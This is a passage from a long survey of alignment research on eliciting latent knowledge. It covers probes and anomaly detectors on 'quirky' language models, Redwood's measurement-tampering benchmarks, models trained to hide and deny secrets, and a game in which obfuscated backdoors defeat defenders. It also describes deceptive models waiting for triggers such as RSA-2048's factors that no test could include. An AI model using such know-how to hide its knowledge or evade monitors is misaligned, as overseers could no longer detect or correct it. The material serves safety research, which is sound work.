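The lower baseline was a probe trained to give Bob's answers, which scored 0.53 on average, and the upper baseline was a probe trained on correct labels with Alice in the prompt, which scored 0.87. The best method, a standard classifier trained with labels on the same paired statements as CCS, scored 0.79 and recovered 75% of the gap between those two scores. It recovered 89% when the training questions were as hard as the test questions. The share recovered ranged from 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in to 40% on science questions.

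These experiments contain a small, real example of two reporters with the same training score. With Alice in the prompt, the correct answer is also what the model is about to say, so a probe can fit the labels by tracking either one. When Bob appeared, probes on the middle layers mostly kept tracking the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes switched to Bob's answer. Mallen and colleagues got good results by choosing the earliest layer that did nearly as well as the best one on the training questions. This rule depends on how computation is arranged in these particular networks, and ARC's breaker could imagine a network where it is arranged differently.

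CCS did worse than the probes with labels. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted on Alice's easy questions. Because it needs no labels, it has the advantage that it can also be fitted on all the questions, but it then recovered only 15%. When the experimenters varied the wording of the prompts for one model, Mistral 7B, the share of the gap that CCS recovered fell from 67% to about zero, while the share for the best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%. On the positive side, CCS rarely switched to Bob's answers.

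### Flagging a wrong answer without correcting it

Mallen and colleagues also tried ARC's later idea of flagging answers that a model produces in an unusual way. They fitted their detector only on Alice's easy questions. For each new question, it measured how far the probe outputs lay from the usual ones, allowing for their normal spread. The detector separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, and almost perfectly on most datasets.

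EleutherAI later found that a detector could do well on this test by noticing that the name Alice was missing, because every ordinary prompt had contained it. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 that signal correct answers and 16 that signal mistakes. They fitted the detectors on prompts with four of the names that signal correct answers, then tested them on names the detectors had never seen. They compared the old and new versions directly for only one detector, on Mistral 7B. Only one task became easier with the change, and many became much harder.

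They then tested many kinds of detector on Mistral 7B and on Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every model and task. Among those that had to catch an anomaly the first time it appeared, the best averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Some detectors failed because Llama never properly learned a few of the quirks, so there was little to detect. But Llama did learn to treat the two groups of names differently on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did little better than chance on them. Johnston and colleagues concluded that such detectors might help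 where mistakes do little harm, but that both the detectors and the tests need to improve before anybody uses the detectors where mistakes could do serious harm.

These results are stronger evidence against the simplified version of ARC's plan than against the full plan. Most of EleutherAI's detectors only check whether the activations look statistically unusual, not whether an explanation of the ordinary answers covers the new one. The detectors that came closest to checking the reasons for an answer estimated how much it would change if parts of the network's activity were replaced. On Mistral, this worked about as well as reading the activations, and on Llama it worked slightly worse. Combining the two methods didn't help. Nobody could test the full plan, because nobody had a way to produce the explanations.

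### A vault made of code

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, built a test closer to the SmartVault. Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues describe it in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) and credit ARC's report as a heavy influence. In the first of their four datasets, each example is a short Python program that creates a vault containing a diamond, after which a robber and a protector each run a few lines of code. The three measurements taken afterwards are the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description includes the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond, leave an equally hard rock, and rewrite the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements are then positive even though the vault contains no diamond.

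A model first learns to predict the measurements, including the false ones. The experimenters then try to turn it into a detector of real diamonds. They have a trusted set of simple programs, where the measurements are always right, and a larger set where some measurements may be wrong but aren't labeled as such. The score is the probability that the detector ranks a real diamond above a faked one.

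In one technique, which Christiano helped devise, experimenters train a probe to recognise failed tampering. If two of three measurements are positive and the third is negative, somebody has probably tried to tamper and failed. The experimenters hope that the probe will also respond to tampering that makes all three measurements positive.

On the vault programs, this and three other techniques clearly beat simple training on the trusted set. Roger and colleagues report in their summary table that all four came close to a probe trained on the true answers, but in their results section they describe none of them as close. The second dataset consists of stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and may deceive its auditor. The technique based on failed tampering did best there but was still far from perfect. On a third dataset, about hidden conditions in instructions for rewriting a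 text, it beat the simple methods by a smaller margin. On the fourth, where the task is to judge whether a program that passes its tests is really correct, no technique beat the simple methods.

Redwood chose this problem partly because it should be easier than ELK in general. First, a system that often tampers will sometimes fail and leave evidence. Second, measurements that agree because the diamond is really there agree for a different reason than faked measurements do. ARC's contest rules let the breaker assume the first advantage away, since undetectable tampering may not resemble detectable tampering. The third and fourth datasets, where the techniques did worst, lack strong evidence from failed tampering. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether this explained the poor results or whether the datasets were unrealistic in some other way.

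### Models with secrets

By 2025 researchers were training models to hide information and then trying to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play Taboo, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They recovered the word both by prompting the model and by inspecting its internals.

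A larger study by the same group, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), found less support for methods that inspect a model's internals. It added a model that follows an encoded instruction and one that knows the user's gender. Both deny this when asked. A weaker model then tried to guess each secret from the evidence that a technique produced. The most effective technique was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model finish it. Methods of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time with the two new models when the questions asked for the secret directly. Inspecting the internals helped less, and almost nothing worked on Taboo.

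The result was weaker because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret often doesn't appear in its activations. ARC's argument concerns knowledge that the predictor uses to make its forecast, which a probe has a better chance of finding. Cywiński and colleagues also corrected an earlier draft, in which internal methods had looked unrealistically good on Taboo. They had trained the model on too little besides the secret, which left traces of it throughout the activations. These traces gave the methods a shortcut, as Alice's name had. The advantage disappeared after the researchers mixed in unrelated conversations.

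In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested models that already concealed facts, so they didn't have to plant secrets. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or deny certain facts, such as those about the Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes state them correctly, so they must know them. On 90 questions about such facts, showing a model examples of truthful answers or training it to be honest about other subjects made it more truthful. Asking the model to judge its own answers caught falsehoods almost as well as asking an uncensored model to judge them. No technique removed all the false answers.

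The nearest thing to ARC's reporter in recent work is the activation oracle, a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in plain English. Karvonen and Chua (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, found that such an oracle could reveal facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning had put into a model, even though the oracle had not been trained on activations from any fine-tuned model. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that training an oracle on activations from secretive "Taboo" models can make it worse, by giving it blind spots for particular concepts.

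*MechELK* (2026) claims higher scores than any of these probing methods, with an average accuracy of 84.7% against 78.5% for CCS. The figures need independent checking. The paper describes a fall in false alarms from 28.4% to 12.7% as a 34% reduction, but the correct figure is 55%.

### What these tests leave out

All of these experimenters know the right answers, or have another model that supplies them, because they need the answers to score their results. A reporter that simulated the experimenters would therefore pass. A probe on a quirky model would get the same score whether it learned "what is true" or "what a well-informed person would say". Redwood's vault experiment does catch a crude human simulator, one that answers like a person who trusts the three measurements. It would not catch a better one that answers like a person who knows every trick the experimenters wrote into the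 programs, and ARC's breaker always moves on to the better simulator.

The experiments also test human concepts, such as whether 317 is the right sum, whether the user is a woman and whether the secret word is "gold". A model trained on human text can be expected to represent these in a form close to the human one. A probe that computes a weighted sum can succeed only if the model represents the answer in a simple form. In ARC's hard cases, "diamond" corresponds to some enormous function of the predictor's whole network, so success with a simple probe is almost no evidence about those cases. Fine-tuning probably makes the tests easier still. Johnston and colleagues often saw their models learn the correct answers before Bob's mistakes, so the models already had the relevant knowledge when they learned the mistakes.

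*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves, in its own formal model, that a training strategy cannot solve ELK if it is indifferent between agents that are all robustly capable, so the strategy must somehow favor the honest ones. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to do this through the evaluator. It trains a language model on judgments from overseers of varying quality, each labelled with its quality, so that the model might draw on its idea of a perfect overseer when people use it. ARC objected to a similar contest proposal that the model might instead simulate a better but still fallible overseer, and the same objection applies here. Experiments can check for this only with overseers that researchers are able to build, which excludes a perfect one.

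The experimenters would mostly accept this, but they argue that a method doesn't have to work in every conceivable world to be worth having. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe can help even if it is no more accurate than the model's output, as long as the two make different mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's yes/no answers are wrong 10% of the time and a probe's 20% of the time, independently. They disagree on 26% of questions. If people can settle those, errors remain only on the 2% of questions where both are wrong. Mallen and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from careless programmers. It may write insecure programs while still representing the flaw, and a probe trained on simple programs could flag the flaw in complicated ones.

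Progress of this kind can also be measured. EleutherAI found that its detectors were relying on names because their scores fell when the names changed. Nobody can run such a check on an argument about a predictor with a trillion times as many nodes as a human's model of the world. This seems a good reason to do both kinds of work, though the calculation above depends heavily on the assumption that the probe and the people err independently. If the vault's search for good-looking plans also has to satisfy the probe, it can settle on exactly the plans that both misjudge. None of Redwood's examples came from such a search. As a next step, Roger and colleagues suggested training agents to tamper in ways their detectors would miss.

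## Measuring and testing heuristic explanations, 2024 and 2025

In 2024, ARC still had no general way to produce the explanations its anomaly detection plan needed, but it published three papers on related problems and a way to score such explanations.

ARC had changed since the contest. For a time it also housed ARC Evals, which Beth Barnes started, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki, to evaluate the capabilities and alignment of advanced AI models. The two groups worked separately and shared an organization mainly for convenience. ARC Evals later left and became METR, while the theorists kept the name ARC. Christiano left in 2024 for a post in the US government, and Jacob Hilton, one of the contest's winners, became ARC's head. The team stayed small. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in the Shallow Review survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to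 ten full-time people worked on the agenda.

### Where ELK stood in the plan

In October 2024, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* divided most of the Alignment Research Center's work between two problems, ELK and alignment robustness. Alignment robustness means that a system keeps trying to do what its operators want even when its inputs are unlike those in its training. The standard example of a failure is deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it detects signs that it is in training.

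ARC hoped to use heuristic explanations for both ELK and robustness. For ELK, an explanation of the ordinary cases would help detect a forecast with an abnormal cause. For robustness, an explanation would help estimate how often a model does something catastrophic, even if nobody has seen it happen. ELK was now one of two central problems for ARC, which was no longer pursuing most of the methods in its 2021 report.

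A commenter on the forum copy objected that this whole structure rested on heuristic explanations, with little evidence to justify giving them that role. The commenter compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who believes that a theory of all physics will come from simple grid worlds like the Game of Life. A respondent from ARC's side firmly defended only the broadest version of the idea, that explanations should be mathematical objects rather than stories people tell. The respondent argued that stories will eventually fail because an advanced AI will have concepts that people have no words for. The respondent was less sure that explanations should start from independence assumptions, and thought that ARC had spent too much effort on exact rules for an estimator to obey.

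### Counting surprise

A computer that searches for explanations needs some way to tell a good one from a bad one. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, published in June 2024, proposes this score:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The first term counts how often the explanation worked out by chance, or how many free choices went into it. The second measures how unlikely the behavior still looks to someone who has the explanation. Both are in bits, and an event of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits of surprise. A good explanation has a much lower total than no explanation. This total develops the rough measure of quality in ARC's 2022 paper.

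ARC's example is a small circuit with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves of the circuit both take the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" on every input anyone tries. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible inputs, so if each output were a coin toss, getting "true" on all of them would be 256 bits of surprise.

| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
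| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, so the second row leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits. The explanation is one bit long because it specifies whether the gate is an OR or an AND.

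The third row adds a pattern in the NOT gates. At the first layer, each gate input in the top half is the opposite of its partner in the bottom half, and in later layers the NOT gates match. If the other gates were random, this opposition would halve at each layer, leaving a correlation of −0.125 between the two inputs to the final gate. Both would then be false slightly less often than chance, and the OR would output "true" with probability 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Describing the pattern takes 15 bits and saves barely more than 15.

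The last row adds 7 bits and completes the explanation. If every AND in the top half matches an OR in the bottom half, and every OR matches an AND, then the bottom half computes the negation of the top, and a statement or its negation is always true. The circuit's designer built it by making a random top half, then copying and negating it, so there should be no better explanation.

Finding the NOT pattern, shown in the third row, is almost worthless by itself, but it makes the complete explanation possible. An automatic search that kept only discoveries with a large immediate benefit would stop at the second row and miss the complete explanation.

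The score also depends on what seemed possible beforehand. The OR gate adds one bit to the score only if AND and OR were equally likely, and nobody has an equivalent list of possibilities for a large language model. ARC described surprise accounting as informal, with many details missing. It hoped to start with a generic explanation containing free parameters and adjust them by gradient descent to minimize the total surprise, probably while the model was training.

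In the circuit, the best explanation is a proof. ARC doesn't expect this in large networks, because a proof must account for every way the parts could interact, including interactions that don't matter. ARC had supported a project in which Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower limits on the accuracy of a small transformer, the type of network used in language models. Shorter proofs gave looser limits. Gabriel Wu, a visitor at ARC, wrote a heuristic explanation of the same network, approximating the errors instead of assuming the worst about each. His estimates were much closer to the true accuracy but came without a guarantee.

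### When a defender can find a trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a simplified form of the detection problem. A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. They treat it as an analogy for deceptive alignment and define it through a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of random inputs and an ordinary function *f* that answers 0 or 1.
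2. Chance selects a trigger *x*\* from the same source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\*, which must differ from *f* on the trigger but on no more than a fraction *ε* of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function, but could win half the time just by guessing. The order of the first three steps is essential because an attacker who knew the trigger before choosing *f* could put a backdoor in *f* and remove it from *f*\*, leaving the defender no way to tell which function was the original.

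The chances of a defender with unlimited computing power depend on *ε* and on how flexible the class of allowed functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can win almost every time if and only if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender's winning strategy is to learn a replacement function from about 1/(5*ε*) random examples of the function it received. There is then at least an 80% chance that the backdoor has altered none of the examples. The defender compares the replacement's answer on the suspicious input with the received function's answer, repeats this with fresh examples, and takes a majority vote. If *d* is 100 and *ε* is one in a million, each replacement learns from about 200,000 examples, and the defender loses at most about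 0.15% of games. If *ε* is one in a thousand, each replacement learns from only about 200 examples, and the guarantee no longer holds.

This strategy can take an exponential amount of time. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can win in a reasonable time whenever the class of functions is easy to learn but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, not when the class includes all circuits of moderate size. In the second case, the attacker starts with a function that uses a secret key to produce random-looking answers. After the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker alters the key so that it reveals nothing about the original answer for that input, writes the opposite answer into the program, and obfuscates the program. A defender with a feasible amount of computation then can't do noticeably better than guessing.

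Obfuscation had also defeated contest proposals that looked for a hidden human simulator. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this exact construction, but Christiano and colleagues think it might well produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense. However, a developer can see the whole training process. In the cryptographic example, a defender with the original key could easily find the trigger, and records of a model's training might help in the same way.

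The most encouraging result for ARC's approach is for decision trees, which read one input bit at a time. The defender only has to count how many bits the tree reads before it produces an output, and suspect a backdoor if the count is too high.

Suppose the original tree has 1,000 possible endpoints and *ε* is 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. If the trigger passes through *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored tree, the two trees disagree on every input with the same answers to all these questions. That is at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of all inputs, so *a* + *b* must be at least 40. Fewer than 0.1% of random inputs pass through 20 or more questions in the original tree, because at most one input in 2²⁰ reaches each endpoint that deep. The trigger must therefore almost always pass through more than 20 questions in the backdoored tree.

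Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it looks at how the function reached its answer. It takes no longer than running the tree once, whereas learning a replacement takes many runs. They have few other examples of mechanistic defences. Thomas Read found a logical formula that defeats a natural one, which is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. His formula differs from a simple formula on exactly one input, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination at least one time in eight, so the combination at each gate looks normal even on the trigger.

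The game is also easier than the problem it represents. A deceptive model's trigger is not chosen at random, and a defence that learns a replacement could reproduce the deception, because a similar learning process produced it.

### Estimating very small probabilities

ARC's other use for explanations is to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that testing would never reveal. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could change the dates on newspaper articles, but a clever model might notice that other details don't fit.

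Testers could instead randomize details such as the president's name, hoping that some combination would trigger the dangerous behavior. Suppose three neurons each respond to one detail, and the model turns dangerous only when all three fire. If each fires independently on one input in 10,000, all three fire together on one in a trillion. Testers would almost certainly never see this, but an estimator that analyzed the network could find the dangerous combination and calculate its probability.

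In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested a much simpler version. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words) or fragments of Python code. The task was to estimate how often a given token would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and found the true probabilities by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned zero.

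Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare output more common and then corrects for the change. If a tester makes an input 1,000 times more likely, each appearance of it counts a thousandth as much. The first method raises the probability of each input token separately, based on how much that token seems to increase the chance of the rare output. The second moves through possible inputs step by step and can account for tokens that matter only in combination.

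The method closest to ARC's ideas, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's final internal state in 65,536 runs. It splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, *a* and *b*, and applies the presumption of independence by pairing every *a* with every *b*. This gives about 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method uses sorting to count the ones that produce the target without checking each one. A simpler baseline fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

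For true probability *p* and estimate *q*, the loss is *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. The averages over the eight kinds of text were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
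| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, step by step | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best on all three models. ARC's method did better than a constant guess, but its advantage shrank with depth. It achieved 71% of importance sampling's improvement over the constant guess with one layer, but only 40% with four. More runs helped up to a point, but the method never matched importance sampling, so Wu and Hilton concluded that the independence assumption caused the gap. The method also examines only the last internal state, and Hilton said he hoped future methods would make much more use of the earlier layers.

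Wu and Hilton still prefer this line of research because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. This is infeasible if the model computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to be hard to reverse, but anyone can easily estimate how often a particular hash occurs by treating the output as random. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of the rare output. With importance sampling, this amounts to the familiar practice of finding bad cases and training on them, but other estimators might reduce risks that nobody can find examples of.

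Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticized Wu and Hilton's scoring in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. The loss is infinite when a method estimates a probability of zero, as importance sampling often does for the rarest tokens. To avoid this, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. They tested the formula on tokens left out of the fit, but in real use nobody would have the true probabilities.

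Parulekar and Liu proposed a loss that stays finite at zero and a new estimator that approaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. The new estimator also works on internal states but doesn't assume that their parts are independent. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new estimator beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more, ARC's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Methods that work on internal states may therefore have more promise than the original ranking suggests, though these results cover only tiny models and single tokens.

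### An estimator that cannot predict its own errors

The third paper, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), returns to the definition of a heuristic estimator and proposes two properties that such a program should have. *G*(*Y* | *Π*) denotes the estimate of a quantity *Y* given a set of arguments *Π*.

Suppose *Y* is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, ..., √120. With no arguments, the best estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90, because the average digit is 4.5. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. A second argument, showing that the next digit is 4, lowers it to 90.

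The first property, iterated estimation, concerns what the program should expect before it sees the second argument. It should expect its later estimate to be 90.5, the same as its current one. If it expected the second argument to lower the estimate, it should already have lowered it. In general, if *Π*′ is part of *Π*,

*G*(*G*(*Y* | *Π*) | *Π*′) = *G*(*Y* | *Π*′).

The second property, error orthogonality, strengthens this by ruling out patterns in the errors. For example, the program should not predict that its estimate of one quantity will be too high whenever its estimate of another is large, since it could then use the second estimate to correct the first.

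These properties formalize what it means to make good use of incomplete arguments, but listing them doesn't provide an estimator that has them. The paper also sketches how such an estimator could be used to detect anomalies and estimate rare events. ARC later said in its forum reply that this kind of work on exact rules had taken too much effort.

### Does everything have an explanation?

For ARC's approach to work in the worst case, every possible behavior of a network must have an explanation, because even a perfect estimator would fail if a network could do something extraordinary for no reason. ARC calls this requirement the no-coincidence principle. The name comes from a paper in which, by ARC's account, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asks why mathematicians sometimes believe that unproved statements are likely to be true.

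ARC's Eric Neyman stated a formal version in *A computational no-coincidence principle*. It concerns reversible circuits, which rearrange strings of bits so that every output comes from exactly one input. A circuit on strings of 3*n* bits has the special property if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output that also ends in *n* zeros.

A random circuit almost never has this property. If *n* is 10, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, inputs to consider, and each output has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should. If the outputs behaved independently, the chance that none ended in ten zeros would be about e^−1,024, or one in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with the property should therefore have some structure that accounts for it.

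The conjecture is that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a short string of advice. The program would accept every circuit with the property when given the right advice for that circuit, and would reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever the advice.

The advice serves as an explanation. It can be weaker than a proof because the program may accept some circuits that lack the property. If the program could never accept such a circuit, the advice would be a short proof, and most computer scientists doubt that statements of this kind always have short proofs.

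Nobody has proved the conjecture. A counterexample could be a serious obstacle for ARC, but a proof would show only that the advice exists, not that anyone could find it. Shallow Review also lists a follow-up by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, who propose wide neural networks as another setting for the conjecture.

### Matolcsi's objections

The Alignment Research Center drew attention to a sequence of posts in which David Matolcsi, a former researcher there, examined the obstacles to its agenda. One obstacle is empirical regularities, which are facts a model has learned from data that nobody can derive from simpler principles. Matolcsi considers them a large unsolved problem for anomaly detection and for estimating rare events. The center's example is the relative value of a queen and a pawn in chess. The rules determine this value in principle, but a model may have learned it just by adjusting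 a weight to match the outcomes of many games.

If the vault's predictor has learned from footage that a guard passes every hour, an anomaly detector's explanation of the ordinary cases must include this as a fact about the data. The detector would explain very little without such facts, but if it allows them too readily, it could also allow a pattern caused by tampering. Matolcsi doesn't expect anomaly detection to solve alignment in the worst case, but he is more hopeful about it than about estimating rare events, because he thinks it could at least produce techniques worth using alongside other safety measures.

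In a forum discussion, a researcher on ARC's side conceded that every realistic application would involve empirical regularities, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. But the researcher thought dealing with them was no harder than explaining systems defined entirely by formal rules, which ARC also had yet to do.

Matolcsi's first objection to estimating rare events concerns the choice of inputs. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each quality appears in two of 10,000 test prompts. All three would coincide in eight prompts out of a trillion if they were independent, but in two out of 10,000 if they always occurred together. The true rate depends on how people write prompts, so examining the model may not reveal it.

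ARC answers that the estimate only has to be as good as the model's own knowledge. If the model has learned that these qualities go together, its weights should reflect this, and a good explanation should include it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable, but it rules out the most practical use of the method, because there is no particular reason for a model to have learned how often users will provoke it into misbehaving.

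Developers could instead use the estimate as a training signal. One system would look for kinds of input on which the estimated risk is high, and training would lower it there. Matolcsi thinks simple versions of this are promising. He doubts the ambitious version, partly because a realistic range of inputs is very hard to describe, and partly because training against an unreliable estimate could lower the estimate without lowering the actual risk.

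A deceptive model could also choose a signal that no test would include. In one of Christiano's examples, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factor. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but any set of test inputs designed today would have a negligible chance of including the correct ones. A risk this small would hardly affect training.

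ARC acknowledges this problem and expects to need more sophisticated estimation, but Matolcsi knew of no proposed solution. In his talk, Hilton suggested that testers might indirectly describe inputs they cannot produce, for instance as "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros". The same approach might cover the factors of RSA-2048, but only if testers thought to include them and an estimator existed that could handle such a description.

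Matolcsi worries most that the estimates may be impossible to make. He imagines giving ChatGPT ten random English words and trying to estimate the probability that it will write at least 100 words ending in a threat to kill the user. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no way to add up their probabilities. ARC again replies that the estimate only has to match what the model knows, or sometimes what the training process "knows". Matolcsi spent a year at ARC trying to understand the version about the training process and still could not explain it.

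The first version has a clearer meaning if the model is scheming. Such a model might have its own estimate of how likely it is to see the signal it is waiting for, and developers would want to know that estimate. But Matolcsi points out that extracting a belief that a model is hiding is the original ELK problem. The belief would appear while the model was planning, so he doesn't see how calculating probabilities over a whole range of inputs would help to extract it.

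## Estimation without sampling and ARC's second contest, 2025 and 2026

Matolcsi had doubted that anyone could estimate how often a large trained model will do something terrible. In 2025 ARC took up an easier problem on which it could measure its progress, estimating a network's average output from its weights. It compared its methods with sampling, the ordinary method of running the network on random inputs and averaging the results. ARC conjectures that, given the right explanation of the network, some method that reasons from the weights will always be at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

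ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes how developers could use such estimates in a training scheme like the one Matolcsi had examined. The scheme searches for risky kinds of input and trains the model to reduce the risk, using a detector that labels each output as catastrophic or not. A model cleverer than the detector could fool it, and catastrophes may be far too rare to show up in random tests. The matching sampling principle addresses only the second problem.

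Suppose an analysis of the detector shows that it goes off only when three independent conditions hold at once. Each holds on one input in a million, so all three hold on one input in 10¹⁸. Random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ trials to find a single catastrophe. Testing each condition separately takes about a million trials, or three million in all, and multiplying the three rates gives the probability that all three conditions hold.

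Three million trials would give only a rough estimate, because a one-in-a-million condition has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million trials. With 100 million trials per condition, the typical error in the product falls to about 17%, and the total of 300 million trials is still more than three billion times smaller than 10¹⁸. As with Matolcsi's three qualities of a prompt, this reduction in trials is possible only if we know that the conditions are independent.

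### The matching sampling principle

Averaging a network's output over *N* random inputs gives an expected squared error of *V*/*N*, where *V* is the variance of the output. ARC wants an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, whatever *N* is. The estimator can use the network's weights and an explanation, *π*, which can't be much longer than the list of weights.

As stated so far, the principle is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context, *c*, and a random remainder, *x*. The explanation has to be ready before anyone draws *c* at random, and the estimator then has to predict the average output over *x* for that context. If *M*(*c*) is the true average and *G*(*c*) is the estimate, the requirement is

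average over *c* of [*G*(*c*) − *M*(*c*)]² ≤ (1/*N*) × average over *c* of *V*(*c*).

A short explanation cannot list the answers for every context, so it has to describe something general about the network.

A stronger version of the principle includes ARC's earlier hope that finding an explanation takes no more work than finding the model. Under this version, a program tracks the network's training and produces the explanation in about the same time, so developers would pay roughly twice as much to train a model they could analyze.

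ARC believes the principle because a surprising average should come either from structure, which an explanation can describe, or from chance, which the estimator can check directly. For example, by a rough argument, a circuit with 100 yes/no inputs should output 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%. About 10,000 random trials would reveal the difference. One possible cause is that several gates share an input, in which case the explanation can include this fact and the estimator can correct its figure without any trials. Another is that only the first ten inputs matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to identify those ten inputs, and the estimator can try every combination.

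If the estimator had time for only 512 of those combinations, it would do only slightly better than sampling. This is why the principle is only that an estimator can match sampling. ARC hopes for a much larger advantage on trained networks, because they have more structure to exploit.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

The principle also requires the estimator to be mechanistic, a term ARC has not formally defined. ARC's working rule, carried over from 2022, is that an estimator must never assume that untried inputs behave like tried ones.

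Suppose a network takes 20 yes/no inputs, which have about a million possible combinations, and a rough argument predicts an average output of 0. Someone tries 100 combinations and gets 1 every time. Ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the combinations it has tried, so its estimate is 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network always outputs 1, the mechanistic estimate is badly wrong and stays wrong until someone explains why the output is always 1.

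The same caution helps when the rough argument is right. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center gives the example of scoring each whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The presumption of independence suggests that the average is close to zero, and it is. If 100 random numbers included 60 scored +1 and 40 scored −1, sampling would put the average at 0.2. A mechanistic estimator would move its estimate only from 0 to 20/2³⁰, or about 0.00000002. It may examine randomly chosen numbers, as long as it doesn't generalize from them.

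The rule also covers a network's parts. If two neurons rise and fall together in 100 test runs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume they always do. ARC wants the rule to be this strict because a deceptive model's parts, like its outputs, could look harmless on every input people think to test.

### Passing statistics through a random network

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on a simple kind of network called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a table of weights, *W*, and changes every negative result to zero. The weights are random, but the algorithm receives one particular network's weights and has to estimate that network's average output when its inputs follow a bell curve.

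The method is cumulant propagation, from ARC's 2022 paper on the presumption of independence. A simple version tracks the neurons' means, *μ*, and the table of their variances and covariances, Σ:

1. Start with the inputs, which have mean 0, variance 1 and no covariance.
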